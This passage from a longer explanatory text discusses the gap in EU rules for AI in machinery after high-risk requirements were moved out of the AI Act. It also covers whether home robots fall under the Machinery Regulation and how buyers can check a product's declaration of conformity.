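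The rules for AI in machines are less settled. An EU law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write them into the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that this leaves a two-year gap. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a person and leaves no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model caused the failure. EUROGIP says that the general safety requirements still apply and that makers can use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime. Both are right, but following those standards is voluntary, so a buyer who wants a record like the five-part log has to ask for it in the contract.

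The Machinery Regulation may not cover a home robot, because it excludes certain household appliances, according to a summary by iTeh Standards. It is unclear whether a humanoid that also walks to the pharmacy counts as a household appliance. A buyer can check which rules the maker thinks apply by reading the product's declaration of conformity, which lists the EU laws the product meets.
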